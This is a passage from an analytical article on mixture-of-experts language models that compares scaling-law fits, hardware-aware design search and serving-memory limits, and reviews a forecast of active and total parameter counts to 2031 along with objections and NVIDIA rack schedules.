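Unlike the Apple equation, this one has terms that grow with r, so it must have a minimum. At 10²⁰ FLOP, with G at 4, the minimum is at a ratio of roughly 250, five times that of the sparsest model in the data. Sarkar and colleagues warn that the penalty near full sparsity comes from the form of the equation and was not measured in any run. At 10²⁴ FLOP the minimum is at about 60, but the curve around it is so flat that ratios of 30 and 100 differ by less than 0.005 in predicted loss. A forecaster therefore could not infer the total parameter count from the equation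 even if it were accurate.

### The gain from a ratio of 8 or 30

Two numbers from these experiments matter for forecasts: the compute multiplier, and the best number of training tokens per active parameter relative to that of a dense model at the same budget. From the plots by Abnar and colleagues, some forecasters have estimated that both are about 3 at a ratio of 8 and about 6 at a ratio of 30. These estimates are rough because they were read by eye from logarithmic plots, but the two fitted equations provide a check.

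| At 10²⁰ FLOP, relative to a dense model | Ratio of 8 | Ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, read from the Apple plots | 3 | 6 |
| Compute multiplier, Apple equation | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Compute multiplier, Amazon equation (G = 4) | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| Tokens per active parameter, read from the Apple plots | 3 | 6 |
| Tokens per active parameter, Apple equation | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Tokens per active parameter, Amazon equation (G = 4) | 3.6 | 7.3 |

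The two equations agree closely on the multiplier, though they are based on different data, designs and definitions of sparsity. For models of this size, a multiplier of 3 to 4 at a ratio of 8, and 6 to 8 at a ratio of 30, seems a fair summary. It also fits the range of about 2 to 7 that Fedus and colleagues reported for their early models.

Each row has weaknesses. Abnar and colleagues held out the runs at 98% sparsity to test their equation. It explained 99% of the variation in the runs it was fitted to but only 68% in the test runs, and a ratio of 30 lies between the two groups. They also define sparsity by the number of experts rather than parameters. In their models, an expert has three times as many parameters as the attention block in the same layer. A layer with one active expert out of eight therefore stores 6.25 times as many parameters as it uses, and a layer with two out of sixteen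 stores 7 times as many. Both look like a ratio of 8 on their plots, and a point that looks like 30 is really about 23 to 26. The Amazon data include no dense models, so the comparison extrapolates that equation below 2, the lowest ratio in the data. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the equation puts the best number of tokens per active parameter in the hundreds, but none of the 150 runs used more than 70.

Cotra's formula left open whether a sparse model's data needs follow its active or total parameters. The token estimates vary, but all fall between what those two rules would give. If data needs followed active parameters, a sparse model would need the same number of tokens per active parameter as a dense one, and every entry in the lower half of the table would be 1. If they followed total parameters in the proportion that Hoffmann and colleagues found, the entries would be 8 and 30. The readings of 3 and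 6 are close to the square roots of 8 and 30 (2.8 and 5.5), as they would be if data needs followed the geometric mean of the two counts. That rule is convenient for forecasting, but the Apple equation gives a weaker effect and the Amazon equation a stronger one.

Neither equation is safe to extend to the largest training runs. At 10²⁴ FLOP and a ratio of 8, the Apple equation gives a compute multiplier of 46 and the Amazon equation gives 2.7. They disagree because of the terms that contain only the ratio. In the Apple equation, with unlimited parameters and data, the loss falls to 1.40 for a dense model and 1.27 for a model with a ratio of 8. This can't be right, because a large enough dense model could reproduce anything a sparse model computes. This error makes the multiplier keep growing with the budget. In the Amazon equation, sparsity instead raises the minimum loss, so the multiplier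 shrinks as the budget grows. Experiments at 10²⁰ FLOP cannot show which equation extrapolates better.

### A limit on total parameters

Because developers have limited memory, Abnar and colleagues also studied models with a fixed total parameter count. In this case there is a best sparsity. Making the model sparser reduces the computation per token, so the same training budget covers more tokens, but past some point each token gets too little processing. The best sparsity rises with the total count, because a large model on a small budget would otherwise be trained on far too few tokens.

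For a fixed total parameter count, the best sparsity falls as the training budget grows. A developer with more compute but the same memory can already train on plenty of tokens, and gains more from activating a larger part of the model. One summary bullet in the paper has sparsity rising with the budget at every model size, but the main text, the appendix and the fitted equation all have it falling. In the fitted surfaces, dense models were best at most budgets for totals up to about 500 million parameters. The equation shows the same trend as the surfaces but gives different values. For 500 million parameters and 10²⁰ FLOP, its minimum is at an active share of about 23%, while the surfaces have a fully dense model. The researchers fitted the equation to runs near the compute-optimal size, and a small model trained on a large budget is far from that size.

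Ludziejewski and colleagues (2025) studied the same limit in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitting a law in active parameters, number of experts and tokens. As Sarkar and colleagues summarise it, adding experts lowers the loss at fixed computation per token but also adds stored parameters, which a compute budget does not limit. In practice, the best number of experts is therefore the largest that fits in memory. Ludziejewski and colleagues argued that expert models can use memory more efficiently than dense ones, and found that a large enough expert model, trained on more tokens, outperforms a dense model with the same total parameters.

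The most direct test of a fixed total parameter count is *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Lo and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Fudan University and the Chinese AI company StepFun. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. Within each series, they held the total parameter count and the training compute fixed and varied the share of parameters active for each token. They first tuned other features of the design, such as the number and width of layers, so that they would not mistake the effects of a poor design for effects of sparsity.

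At 2 billion parameters and 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the best model activated 20% of its parameters, a total-to-active ratio of 5. Models with an active share between about 15% and 48% beat a dense model of the same size and training compute. The best one came close to a dense model trained with nearly twice the compute, but it needed 299 billion training tokens, while the dense model with the same compute used 65 billion. For developers short of text, Li and colleagues tried repeating a fixed set of tokens until the compute ran out. At 7 billion parameters, this raised the loss only slightly, and the expert models still beat the dense one.

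Li and colleagues found the same best active share, 20%, at 7 billion parameters and similar results at 3 billion. They concluded that the best share does not depend on model size, which contradicts Abnar and colleagues, and suggested that the Apple models had been trained too little, on 10²⁰ FLOP each. But only one of the five Apple budgets was 10²⁰, and the largest, 10²¹, slightly exceeds what Li and colleagues spent on each 2-billion-parameter model in the comparison.

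The disagreement is smaller than it seems. When Li and colleagues moved from 2 to 7 billion parameters, they also tripled the compute. According to Abnar and colleagues, the best sparsity rises with total parameter count and falls with training budget, so the two changes partly cancel. The Apple equation gives a best active share of about 20% for the smaller series, the share Li and colleagues measured, and about 13% for the larger. It predicts a difference in loss of only about 0.004 between 13% and 20%, which would be hard to detect.

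The 20% figure is also imprecise. Between active shares of 17% and 44%, the measured error varied by about 1%. The run at 27% used a single large expert per token, a setting that Li and colleagues had already found to be poor. The runs from 9% to 20% used many small experts, though the sparsest of them also ran only one at a time. No run used small experts at active shares between 20% and 35%, so the true optimum for their 2-billion-parameter models could lie anywhere in that gap, at a ratio between 3 and 5.

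### What a cluster can deliver

A fixed total is still an assumption, which in training comes from the hardware. Wan and colleagues treat total parameters and computation per token as independent quantities and argue that matching computation per token is not enough for a fair comparison of designs. Sarkar and colleagues say that the law fitted in *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same variables as the Apple law. They object that, like most such laws, it leaves out hardware efficiency, which they include in their own calculation.

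A developer buys time on chips. The chips' peak speed multiplied by that time gives the maximum number of operations they could perform. Utilisation is the fraction of this maximum that becomes useful computation, which is the 6AD operations the model requires.

Sparse models lower the utilisation in two ways. First, chips spend time sending each token to whichever chip holds its experts and sending the result back. Second, the matrix products become smaller, and chips are much less efficient at many small products than at one large one. In one configuration from the Amazon study, a chip processes 8,192 tokens at a time and each token uses 2 of 96 experts. A dense block would multiply all 8,192 vectors by the same matrix, whereas an expert receives about 171 of them on average. Treating the small products as one large product can overstate the chip's efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

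Sarkar and colleagues timed these operations on NVIDIA's B200 chips and built a model that predicts a design's utilisation. Its average error was below 15% in tests on models with up to 18 billion active parameters. They combined it with their loss equation in a procedure called MOSAIC, which searches a list of possible designs for the one with the lowest predicted loss for a given cluster and amount of time.

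With this change, a best sparsity appears. In a small example with 32 chips and five days, the best design for a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP was the sparsest allowed, with 98.5% of parameters inactive. But the cluster could not perform that many operations in five days for any design with more than 96% of parameters inactive. When each design was limited to the tokens it could process in that time, the best one was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design on the same hardware.

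A larger example shows why a forecaster can't always start from training compute. In 20 days, 256 chips could perform at most about 10²⁴ FLOP. MOSAIC selected a model with 14.5 billion active parameters and 95.6% of its parameters inactive, which implies about 330 billion in total. It would run at 12% utilisation and train on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A denser design would have performed 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP on the same chips but ended with a higher loss. The useful training compute therefore depends on the design, so a forecaster who knows only the number of chips and days has to predict the compute and both parameter counts together.

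Sarkar and colleagues then varied the time from 10 to 40 days and the cluster from 128 to 1,024 chips. The best inactive share stayed between 91.5% and 96.3%, or ratios between about 12 and 27, and showed no trend with the budget. The best active count stayed near 14 or 15 billion as the time increased and reached 34 and 58 billion on the two largest clusters. A ratio that stays within a factor of about two as the budget grows would be useful to a forecaster, but the largest run used to fit the loss equation took 8.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 150 times less than the 20-day example.

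To test the predictions, the team trained four of the selected designs on 64 chips, each on more than 200 billion tokens.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Ratio | Predicted utilisation | Measured utilisation (fastest run = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 billion | 8.5 billion | 29 | 14.0% | 0.84 |
| 126 billion | 5.6 billion | 23 | 11.6% | 0.69 |
| 66 billion | 8.5 billion | 8 | 21.8% | 0.91 |
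| 66 billion | 7.3 billion | 9 | 23.3% | 1.00 |

The measured speeds matched the predicted order, but the losses gave weaker support. The two sparsest models had the lowest losses, as predicted. When loss is plotted against useful computation, the 126-billion-parameter model was ahead for much of training, and the 250-billion-parameter model caught up only near 10²² FLOP, where its lead was no larger than the noise. When loss is plotted against hardware time, the larger model took the lead much earlier. Sarkar and colleagues call this an early validation, which seems right given four runs and a narrow margin.

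The speeds also cast doubt on the exact optimum. Two of the models have the same 8.5 billion active parameters but ratios of 8 and 29. MOSAIC predicted that the sparser one would run 36% slower, but in the real runs it was only 8% slower. If extra experts slow training that much less than the procedure assumes, the best design on a real cluster would be sparser than the one it selects. Sarkar and colleagues describe their training software as fairly basic, and better software would probably make the optimum sparser still. Hardware throughput can therefore produce a best ratio, but its value depends on the quality of the engineering.

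### Predicting the active count from the total

If the missing constraint is a limit on total parameters, the laws should predict a real model's active count from its training compute and total parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For that total and compute, the Apple equation has its lowest loss at about 32 billion active parameters. The Amazon equation gives 48 billion with G at 4 and 40 billion with G at 8, the value closer to DeepSeek's design. A constant active share of 20%, as Li and colleagues propose, would give 134 billion.

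The evidence doesn't justify expecting agreement this close. Both equations are extrapolated to budgets more than 3,000 times larger than those of the runs behind them, and the same extrapolation made them disagree badly about the compute multiplier. The Amazon equation also fails the corresponding test on the 2-billion-parameter models of Li and colleagues, predicting a best active share of about 2% when the measured optimum was near 20%. DeepSeek's engineers also had reasons unrelated to training loss to keep the active count low, since it affects the cost of running the model. Still, the prediction from two inputs is far closer than the 166 billion that the dense rule gives from training compute alone.

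Something other than the training budget must determine the total parameter count, but for large developers it is unlikely to be the training cluster's memory. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so the 330-billion-parameter model from the Amazon example would take up about 5.3 terabytes, or the memory of 30 of the cluster's 256 B200 chips. By the same arithmetic, a cluster of 100,000 such chips could hold about 10¹⁵ parameters, three times Cotra's central figure for a transformative model and more than a thousand times the size of DeepSeek-V3. Traffic between chips would slow training long before that point, but the measured slowdown at a ratio of 29 was small. Large developers are more likely to be limited by the hardware that serves the finished model to users, which has to hold all the parameters in fast memory on a much smaller group of chips.

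## How serving hardware limits total parameters, and a forecast to 2031

To serve a trained model, a company loads it into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside each AI chip. The chip itself can hold only a small part of a large model at once, so it rereads the weights from HBM on every forward pass. An expert model uses only some of its weights for each token, but this reduces the reading by less than one might expect.

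To process a single token, the chips read only 8 of the 256 routed experts in each expert layer of DeepSeek-V3, or 3%. But companies group many users' requests into a batch, and different tokens go to different experts. If the router chose at random, a batch of 32 tokens would use 64% of the experts, a batch of 100 would use 96%, and a batch of 300 would use nearly all of them. The chips therefore read nearly the whole model for each large batch, so the minimum time per pass depends on total parameters.

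The amount of arithmetic still depends on active parameters, and it limits speed during prefill, when the model processes the prompt. The model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so thousands of tokens share one reading of the weights. During decoding, the model generates its answer one token at a time, with a new pass for each token, so memory reading limits speed.

Most tokens that models process are input. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, input made up 98% of the tokens processed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Active parameters therefore determine much of the cost of running a model and affect how many copies a given stock of chips can run. Total parameters limit how fast each copy can generate output.

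### Epoch AI's comparison with dense models

Epoch AI compared expert and dense models in both stages, using GPT-4 as its example. GPT-4 is rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters and to run 2 of its 16 experts for each token. Epoch AI estimated how large a dense model would have to be to put the same load on each part of the hardware.

| Load on the hardware | Dense model with the same load |
|---|---|
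| Arithmetic | 275 billion parameters |
| Reading weights from memory | 1,800 billion |
| Running layers one after another | 400 billion |
| Moving data between chips | 635 billion |

GPT-4 behaves like the 275-billion-parameter dense model in prefill, and also in slow decoding if the batches are very large. To decode faster, a company has to split each layer across more chips, which then spend time exchanging results. Epoch AI gives the example of Llama 3.3, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, on eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips. At a batch of about 300 tokens, arithmetic and memory reading would each take 5 milliseconds, and exchanging the results of the feed-forward blocks would take another 2.7. Smaller batches reduce this traffic, but then the chips spend most of their time reading memory, and a low active parameter count no longer helps.

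Expert models depend on memory speed over a wider range of batch sizes than dense models do. DeepSeek-V3 does about one eighteenth as much arithmetic per stored parameter as a dense model, so its batch would have to be about 18 times larger, or more than 5,000 tokens, before arithmetic took as long as reading the parameters from memory.

For fast decoding with short contexts, Epoch AI combined the loads in a weighted average, giving half the weight to memory reading and a quarter each to the number of layers and the traffic between chips. By this measure, GPT-4 decodes like a dense model with about 950 billion parameters. As a rule of thumb, a model that uses one eighth of its experts decodes like a dense model 50% of its total size, and one that uses a quarter decodes like a dense model 65% of its total size. The weighting is a rough assumption. The calculation also treats each expert as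 a full feed-forward block, so the 50% figure may not apply to designs such as DeepSeek-V3, which has hundreds of small experts. Epoch AI concluded that a model's serving speed is a better guide to its total parameter count than to its active count, and this holds for those designs too.

### From reading time to a cap on size

In a 2026 analysis, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling, forecast both counts up to 2031. He began with the largest model that a company could serve at an acceptable speed.

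His unit is the scale-up system, a group of chips linked closely enough to split every layer between them. NVIDIA's H100 server has eight chips, and its later GB200 rack, which uses the Oberon design, has 72 chip packages. If a model is too large for one system, several systems can form a pipeline, where each holds a consecutive set of layers and passes tokens to the next. A pipeline needs only one slow transfer per boundary between systems, while spreading each layer's experts over several systems needs slow transfers at every layer. DeepSeek did spread its experts this way, but limited each token to experts on at most four servers per layer to reduce those transfers.

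HBM also has to hold the KV cache, the vectors from earlier tokens that the attention blocks use. Every request has its own cache. Nesov assumes that weights fill half the memory and KV caches fill the other half.

Let t be the time a system needs to read all its memory once, and n the number of systems in the pipeline. All memory stacks work in parallel, so t is also the time to read one stack. Each system reads its weights in t / 2, which adds up to n × t / 2 over the pipeline. It reads caches only for the requests it is currently processing, which are 1 / n of the total, so cache reading adds t / 2 over the whole pipeline. A full pass takes

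(n + 1) × t / 2.

Nesov's target is 80 tokens per second for each user. He assumes that the model drafts several tokens ahead and checks them together, so that each pass produces three tokens on average. A pass may then take 3 / 80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds, which gives

n + 1 ≤ 75 milliseconds / t.

A GB200 rack reads its memory in 24 milliseconds. Since 75 / 24 is 3.1, the pipeline can have two racks. Together they have almost 28 terabytes of HBM, half of it for weights. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, that half holds about 27 trillion parameters (27T). The same calculation gives the other caps.

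| Scale-up system | HBM per system | Time to read it | Systems in pipeline | Cap on total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3T |
| H200 server | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1T |
| GB200 rack | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27T |
| GB300 rack | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20T |
| Rubin rack | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83T |
| Rubin Ultra in a Kyber rack | 110 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 442T |
| Eight linked Kyber racks, first Feynman chips | 590 TB | 16 ms | 3 | 1,700T |
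| Eight linked Kyber racks, later Feynman chips | 740 TB | 14 ms | 4 | 2,900T |

Memory speed matters as much as capacity. The GB300 rack has 50% more memory than the GB200 but reads it no faster, so its cap is lower. The Rubin rack has as much memory as the GB300 and reads it almost three times as fast, which raises the cap fourfold.

Some figures for future hardware are guesses. Nesov assumes 768 gigabytes of memory per package for Rubin Ultra, NVIDIA's chip for 2027, but NVIDIA has announced one terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). The larger memory would take longer to read and shorten the pipeline to three racks, but three racks with 147 terabytes each give the same cap of 442T.

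Nesov treats the caps as soft, and they depend a good deal on the target speed. At 85 tokens per second instead of 80, the GB200 pipeline shrinks from two racks to one and the cap falls by half. At 60 tokens per second, the pipeline can use three racks and the cap is 41T. His formula leaves out the time for arithmetic and communication between chips, and he expects the real speed to be about 60 tokens per second where the formula gives 80. If communication took as long as reading memory, as Epoch AI assumed for fast decoding, the speed would be closer to 40. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 4 would halve every cap.

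### Active parameters from the training budget

Nesov bases his forecast of active parameters on training compute. He assumes three months of training at 40% of the chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. For 2026, he assumes 200,000 H100 chips or their equivalent, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For later years, he estimates how much power a leading company will devote to a single training run and how many chips that power can run. His power estimates rise from 1 gigawatt for a 2027 model to 11 gigawatts for a 2031 model.

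He then needs the best number of tokens per active parameter. For a dense model, he takes about 40 from Meta's report on Llama 3. He multiplies this by 3 at a total-to-active ratio of 8 and by 6 at a ratio of 30, the readings from the Apple plots, to get 120 and 240. If k is the number of tokens per active parameter, C = 6AD becomes C = 6kA², so

A = √(C / 6k).

For 2026, at a ratio of 8, this gives 1.3T active parameters, about 10T in total and 160T training tokens.

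Nesov assumes that a company has up to 200T unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. From 2027 on, the formula requires more than that. For a 2028 model with a budget of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and a ratio of 30, it gives 3.7T active parameters and 900T tokens, 4.5 times the supply. He splits the shortfall equally between a larger model and repeated data, so each accounts for a factor of 2.1, the square root of 4.5. The active count rises to 7.9T, and the company trains on its 200T tokens 2.1 times. Training compute stays the same because the number of tokens processed falls by the same factor as the active count rises.

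The full forecast follows. Each cap is for the hardware that Nesov expects companies to have widely installed by that year. He made no estimate for hardware newer than 2030, so the last row repeats the 2030 cap.

| Year | Training FLOP | Ratio | Active parameters | Total parameters | Cap on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8 | 0.17T | 1.4T | 1.3T |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 8 | 0.53T | 4.2T | 1.1–1.3T |
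| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 8 | 0.9T | 7.2T | 27T |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 1.3T | 10T | 20–27T |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 3.8T | 30T | 83T |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 30 | 7.9T | 240T | 442T |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 30 | 22T | 650T | 1,700T |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 30 | 26T | 790T | 2,900T |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 30 | 48T | 1,400T | 2,900T |

The 2024 total is more than three times the cap. Nesov concludes that the largest models of that year must have been either smaller than compute-optimal or slow and expensive to run. From 2025 on, the totals are well below the cap.

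Between 2026 and 2028, total parameters rise 24-fold but active parameters only sixfold. Only the growth in active parameters raises the price in Nesov's estimate. He supposes that the 2026 model in the table is Anthropic's Mythos 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens. Six times the active parameters would require six times the arithmetic per token, but he expects arithmetic to be 1.8 times cheaper on Rubin chips than on GB200 chips. The 2028 model would then cost about $33 per million input tokens, 3.3 times as much. He has no inside knowledge that Mythos 5 is this size, so the ratio is more useful than the dollar figure.

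### How much the totals depend on the ratio

The ratio of 30 is the least secure number in the forecast. Nesov's equations give an active parameter count for a chosen ratio, but they don't determine the ratio. He uses 8 through 2027, partly because a model with a ratio of 30 would have 96T parameters that year and exceed the cap of 83T. After 2027 he uses 30, which the Kyber racks would allow.

Intermediate ratios would fit on the earlier hardware. If tokens per active parameter rise smoothly between his two values, a ratio of 20 gives about 21T total parameters in 2026, within the GB200 cap, and 67T in 2027. A ratio of about 60 would still fit under the 2028 cap. Nesov thinks ratios of 45 to 70 are too high for the largest model anyone has yet attempted. This is a judgement about engineering risk, not based on a loss curve or memory limit.

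Once data runs short, his rules reduce to a single expression for the active count:

A = (C / 6)^0.75 / (k^0.25 × U^0.5),

where U is the number of unique tokens. The ratio affects A only through k, and only through its fourth root. The table shows how the 2028 forecast responds when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption for 2028 | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov's values, ratio of 30 | 7.9T | 240T |
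| Ratio of 8 | 9.4T | 75T |
| Ratio of 60 | 7.2T | 430T |
| Half the training compute | 4.7T | 140T |
| Four times as many tokens per active parameter | 5.6T | 170T |
| 400T unique tokens | 5.6T | 170T |
| 100T unique tokens | 11T | 330T |
| Whole shortfall made up by repeating data | 3.7T | 110T |
| Whole shortfall made up by a larger active count | 17T | 500T |

As the ratio rises from 8 to 30, the total triples while the active count changes by less than a fifth. The MOSAIC procedure of Sarkar and colleagues, which accounts for how expert layers slow training, selected ratios between about 12 and 27. With those ratios, Nesov's formula would give totals of about 110T to 220T, all below his figure.

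The data shortage makes the active count far less certain. The last two rows differ by a factor of 4.5 in both counts, and for 2031 the same two extremes differ by a factor of 15. Nesov took the equal split from a 2026 study that, as he puts it, only vaguely suggests it. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that companies might repeat data more and enlarge the model less, which would lower both counts, since repetition raised the loss of their 7-billion-parameter model only slightly. But even if all 7 billion of its parameters had been active, their model would have had only about a thousandth as many active parameters as this one.

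### Objections and replies

Critics questioned extrapolating from small experiments to the largest training runs. The readings of 3 and 6 come from models trained with at most 10²¹ FLOP, and the 2031 budget is about 220 million times larger. Nesov replied that he expects the best number of tokens per parameter to stay roughly stable, and uses whatever measurements of it he can find.

That is weak evidence for 240 tokens per parameter at 10²⁹ FLOP, but the fourth root reduces the effect of any error on the active parameter count. At a ratio of 30, the equations fitted to the Apple and Amazon experiments give 3.3 and 7.3 instead of his 6. With those values, the 2028 active count would be 9.2T or 7.5T instead of 7.9T.

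One critic recommended Farseer, a newer scaling law in which the best number of tokens per parameter rises with training compute. Farseer fits a formula with nine constants to experiments of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The older formula, from Hoffmann and colleagues, has five constants and still explains 99.17% of the variation in the Farseer data. But the critic found that the older formula's predictions are too high in some regions and too low in others, in a pattern that chance would produce about twice in a billion cases. He wasn't sure that the nine-constant formula was the right remedy.

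Nesov declined to choose between the formulas because he uses only the ratio of tokens to parameters, not the shape of the loss curve. This doesn't fully answer the critic's objection that the ratio changes with compute. If the ratio were four times higher by 2028, the active parameter count would fall from 7.9T to 5.6T, a modest change for a forecast of this kind, and the company would have to repeat its data three times instead of twice.

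The same critic pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows how much training data they have. Images, video and code collected from users could add a lot to the 200T tokens. He also cited research in which a token of code reduced the loss less than a token of ordinary text, which suggests that counting tokens overstates the value of some data. Nesov's supply figure is an assumption, and doubling it lowers both counts by about 30%. More data would also make high ratios more attractive, because sparser models need more tokens per active parameter and, as Nesov accepts, help less when data is scarce.

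The longest disagreement was over how sparse the largest models are. Open models from Chinese companies often have ratios of total to active parameters near 20 or above, so critics saw no reason for American companies with more resources to stop at 8. Nesov thinks greater resources should lead to lower ratios. He argues that the Chinese companies lack the compute to train a model with many active parameters, so they add inactive ones until the total reaches about a trillion, roughly what their servers can handle. A company with more compute but the same limit on total parameters would do better to activate a larger share of them. Abnar and colleagues' results support this, since the best sparsity at a fixed total falls as the training budget grows. One critic said the argument had made him more open to lower ratios for the largest models, at least where data is scarce.

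The argument weakens once memory is plentiful, and Nesov himself then expects higher ratios. He cites the Apple plots, where the advantage of sparsity seemed to have no upper limit. Another participant objected that this might be trivial, because with unlimited data and storage a program could look up every answer in a giant table and compute almost nothing, which has little bearing on real neural networks. The objection seems fair against unlimited sparsity, but ratios of 8 to 30 lie largely within the range that Abnar and colleagues tested.

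Other readers doubted that models would grow to fill the available memory, since some new open models are smaller than their predecessors and perform about as well. Nesov replied that small models can improve without making large ones less useful. He expects the largest models to be at least about as big as his estimates, because extra total parameters cost little as long as the model fits within a few scale-up systems.

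The extra experts do increase the time spent reading memory, however. On four Kyber racks, the weights of the 240T model would occupy 120 of 442 terabytes. Each pass would read all 120, plus about 80 terabytes of caches for the requests in that batch. The 75T model has 37.5 terabytes of weights and leaves room for about 101 terabytes of caches per pass. If both models need the same cache per request, each pass of the smaller model could serve a quarter more requests and still finish sooner, and the larger model would take about 1.8 times as much memory time per output token. A company would accept that only if the extra experts made the model noticeably better.

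Spreading experts over many systems could also make models above the cap practical, as DeepSeek did on a smaller scale with its servers. Nesov agrees this is possible but doubts it would be worth the loss of speed, because every token would have to move between systems twice per layer.

### The Kyber and Feynman schedule

The jump to 240T in 2028 depends on NVIDIA's Kyber rack. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA planned in March 2026 to launch the rack in 2027 with 144 Rubin Ultra packages and follow it with the Feynman chip in 2028. Nesov allows about a year after launch for companies to install enough racks, which puts the model in 2028. His system of eight linked Kyber racks also has a basis in NVIDIA's plans. *「銅配線はまだ重要か? 答えはYesだ」 NVIDIA CEOジェンスンが語った2028年ロードマップとNVLink 8の衝撃* (大原, 2026) describes a Kyber-based system on the 2028 roadmap called NVL1152, and 1,152 is eight times 144.

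In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028. The delay was caused by the midplane, a large circuit board inside the rack that is hard to manufacture, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*. SemiAnalysis also said that NVIDIA had cancelled its fallback, a pair of joined current-generation racks, after cloud companies objected to its layout and the work of operating it. According to James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, that would leave Rubin Ultra without a proven way to grow beyond the existing Oberon rack.

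NVIDIA denied the report of a Kyber delay. Supply-chain sources in Taiwan said the problem was unlikely to change the company's chip roadmap (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). A week later the company said its roadmap was intact. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, promised "giant amounts" of Rubin machines but did not address the reported delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). In November, after Huang's departure, interim chief executive Colette Kress said the roadmap was on track. She also announced nearly $20 billion in revenue from the first quarter of Rubin shipments (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

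These assurances don't settle the matter, because the chip roadmap can stay on schedule while the rack that joins 144 packages arrives late, and Nesov's cap depends on the rack. Around the same time, 聯合新聞網's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* repeated an unconfirmed industry report that a memory shortage had pushed large-scale shipments of Rubin into the first half of 2027. The revenue figure shows that shipments had begun, but they may still have increased more slowly than NVIDIA had planned. Feynman was still due in 2028.

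If Kyber launches in 2028, companies would not have enough Kyber racks until 2029 under Nesov's one-year rule, so the largest 2028 models would have to run on Oberon racks. With ordinary Rubin chips, those racks would cap total parameters at 83T. His equations would then limit the ratio of total to active parameters to about 9, and the active count would rise from 7.9T to about 9.3T. If an Oberon rack could hold 72 Rubin Ultra packages, the cap would be about 221T, slightly below his forecast of 240T.

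The delay could also carry over to the Feynman systems, since NVIDIA plans to build them from Kyber racks. If they also arrived a year late, the cap in 2029 would be 442T instead of 1,700T, and that year's model would have a ratio of about 19 instead of 30. Even the first Feynman systems could hold the 1,400T model forecast for 2031, so a one-year delay wouldn't change the forecast for that year. Google designs its own chips and doesn't depend on Kyber, and SemiAnalysis thought the delay might give Google and the chip maker AMD an advantage. A company with access to other large scale-up systems may therefore be able to serve more total parameters in 2028 than the NVIDIA schedule implies.

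## The two counts in released models

Raw parameter counts stopped tracking computation in 2021. GPT-3, a dense model from the year before, has 175 billion parameters and needs about 350 billion FLOP per token. The largest Switch Transformer of Fedus and colleagues has about 1.6 trillion parameters but needs less computation per token, because it runs only one expert per expert layer. Its total-to-active ratio is far above 9, roughly the ratio at which a model of its size would need as much computation per token as GPT-3. A chart of the largest parameter counts would show about a ninefold increase in 2021, although computation per token had fallen. It would then show a decrease three years later for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

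A useful record therefore needs both counts. Developers of open-weight models, who publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, usually state both.

| Model | Developer | Date | Total | Active | Ratio | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral AI | 2024 | 140B | at least 35B | under 4 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Dec 2024 | 671B | 37B | 18 | 14.8T |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | by Jul 2025 | 235B | 22B | 11 | – |
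| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | Jul 2025 | 1,040B | 32.6B | 32 | 15.5T |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | Dec 2025 | 675B | 41B | 16 | – |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | Dec 2025 | 31.6B | 3.2B | 10 | – |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | by Apr 2026 | 120B | 12B | 10 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Apr 2026 | 1,600B | 49B | 33 | 33T |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | Apr 2026 | 284B | 13B | 22 | 32T |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | by Jun 2026 | 397B | 17B | 23 | – |
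| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | by Jun 2026 | 754B | 40B | 19 | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | Jun 2026 | 550B | 55B | 10 | 20T |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Jul 2026 | 2,800B | 104B | 27 | – |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | Aug 2026 | 688B | 33B | 21 | 8.2T |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | Nov 2026 | 1,050B | 52B | 20 | – |

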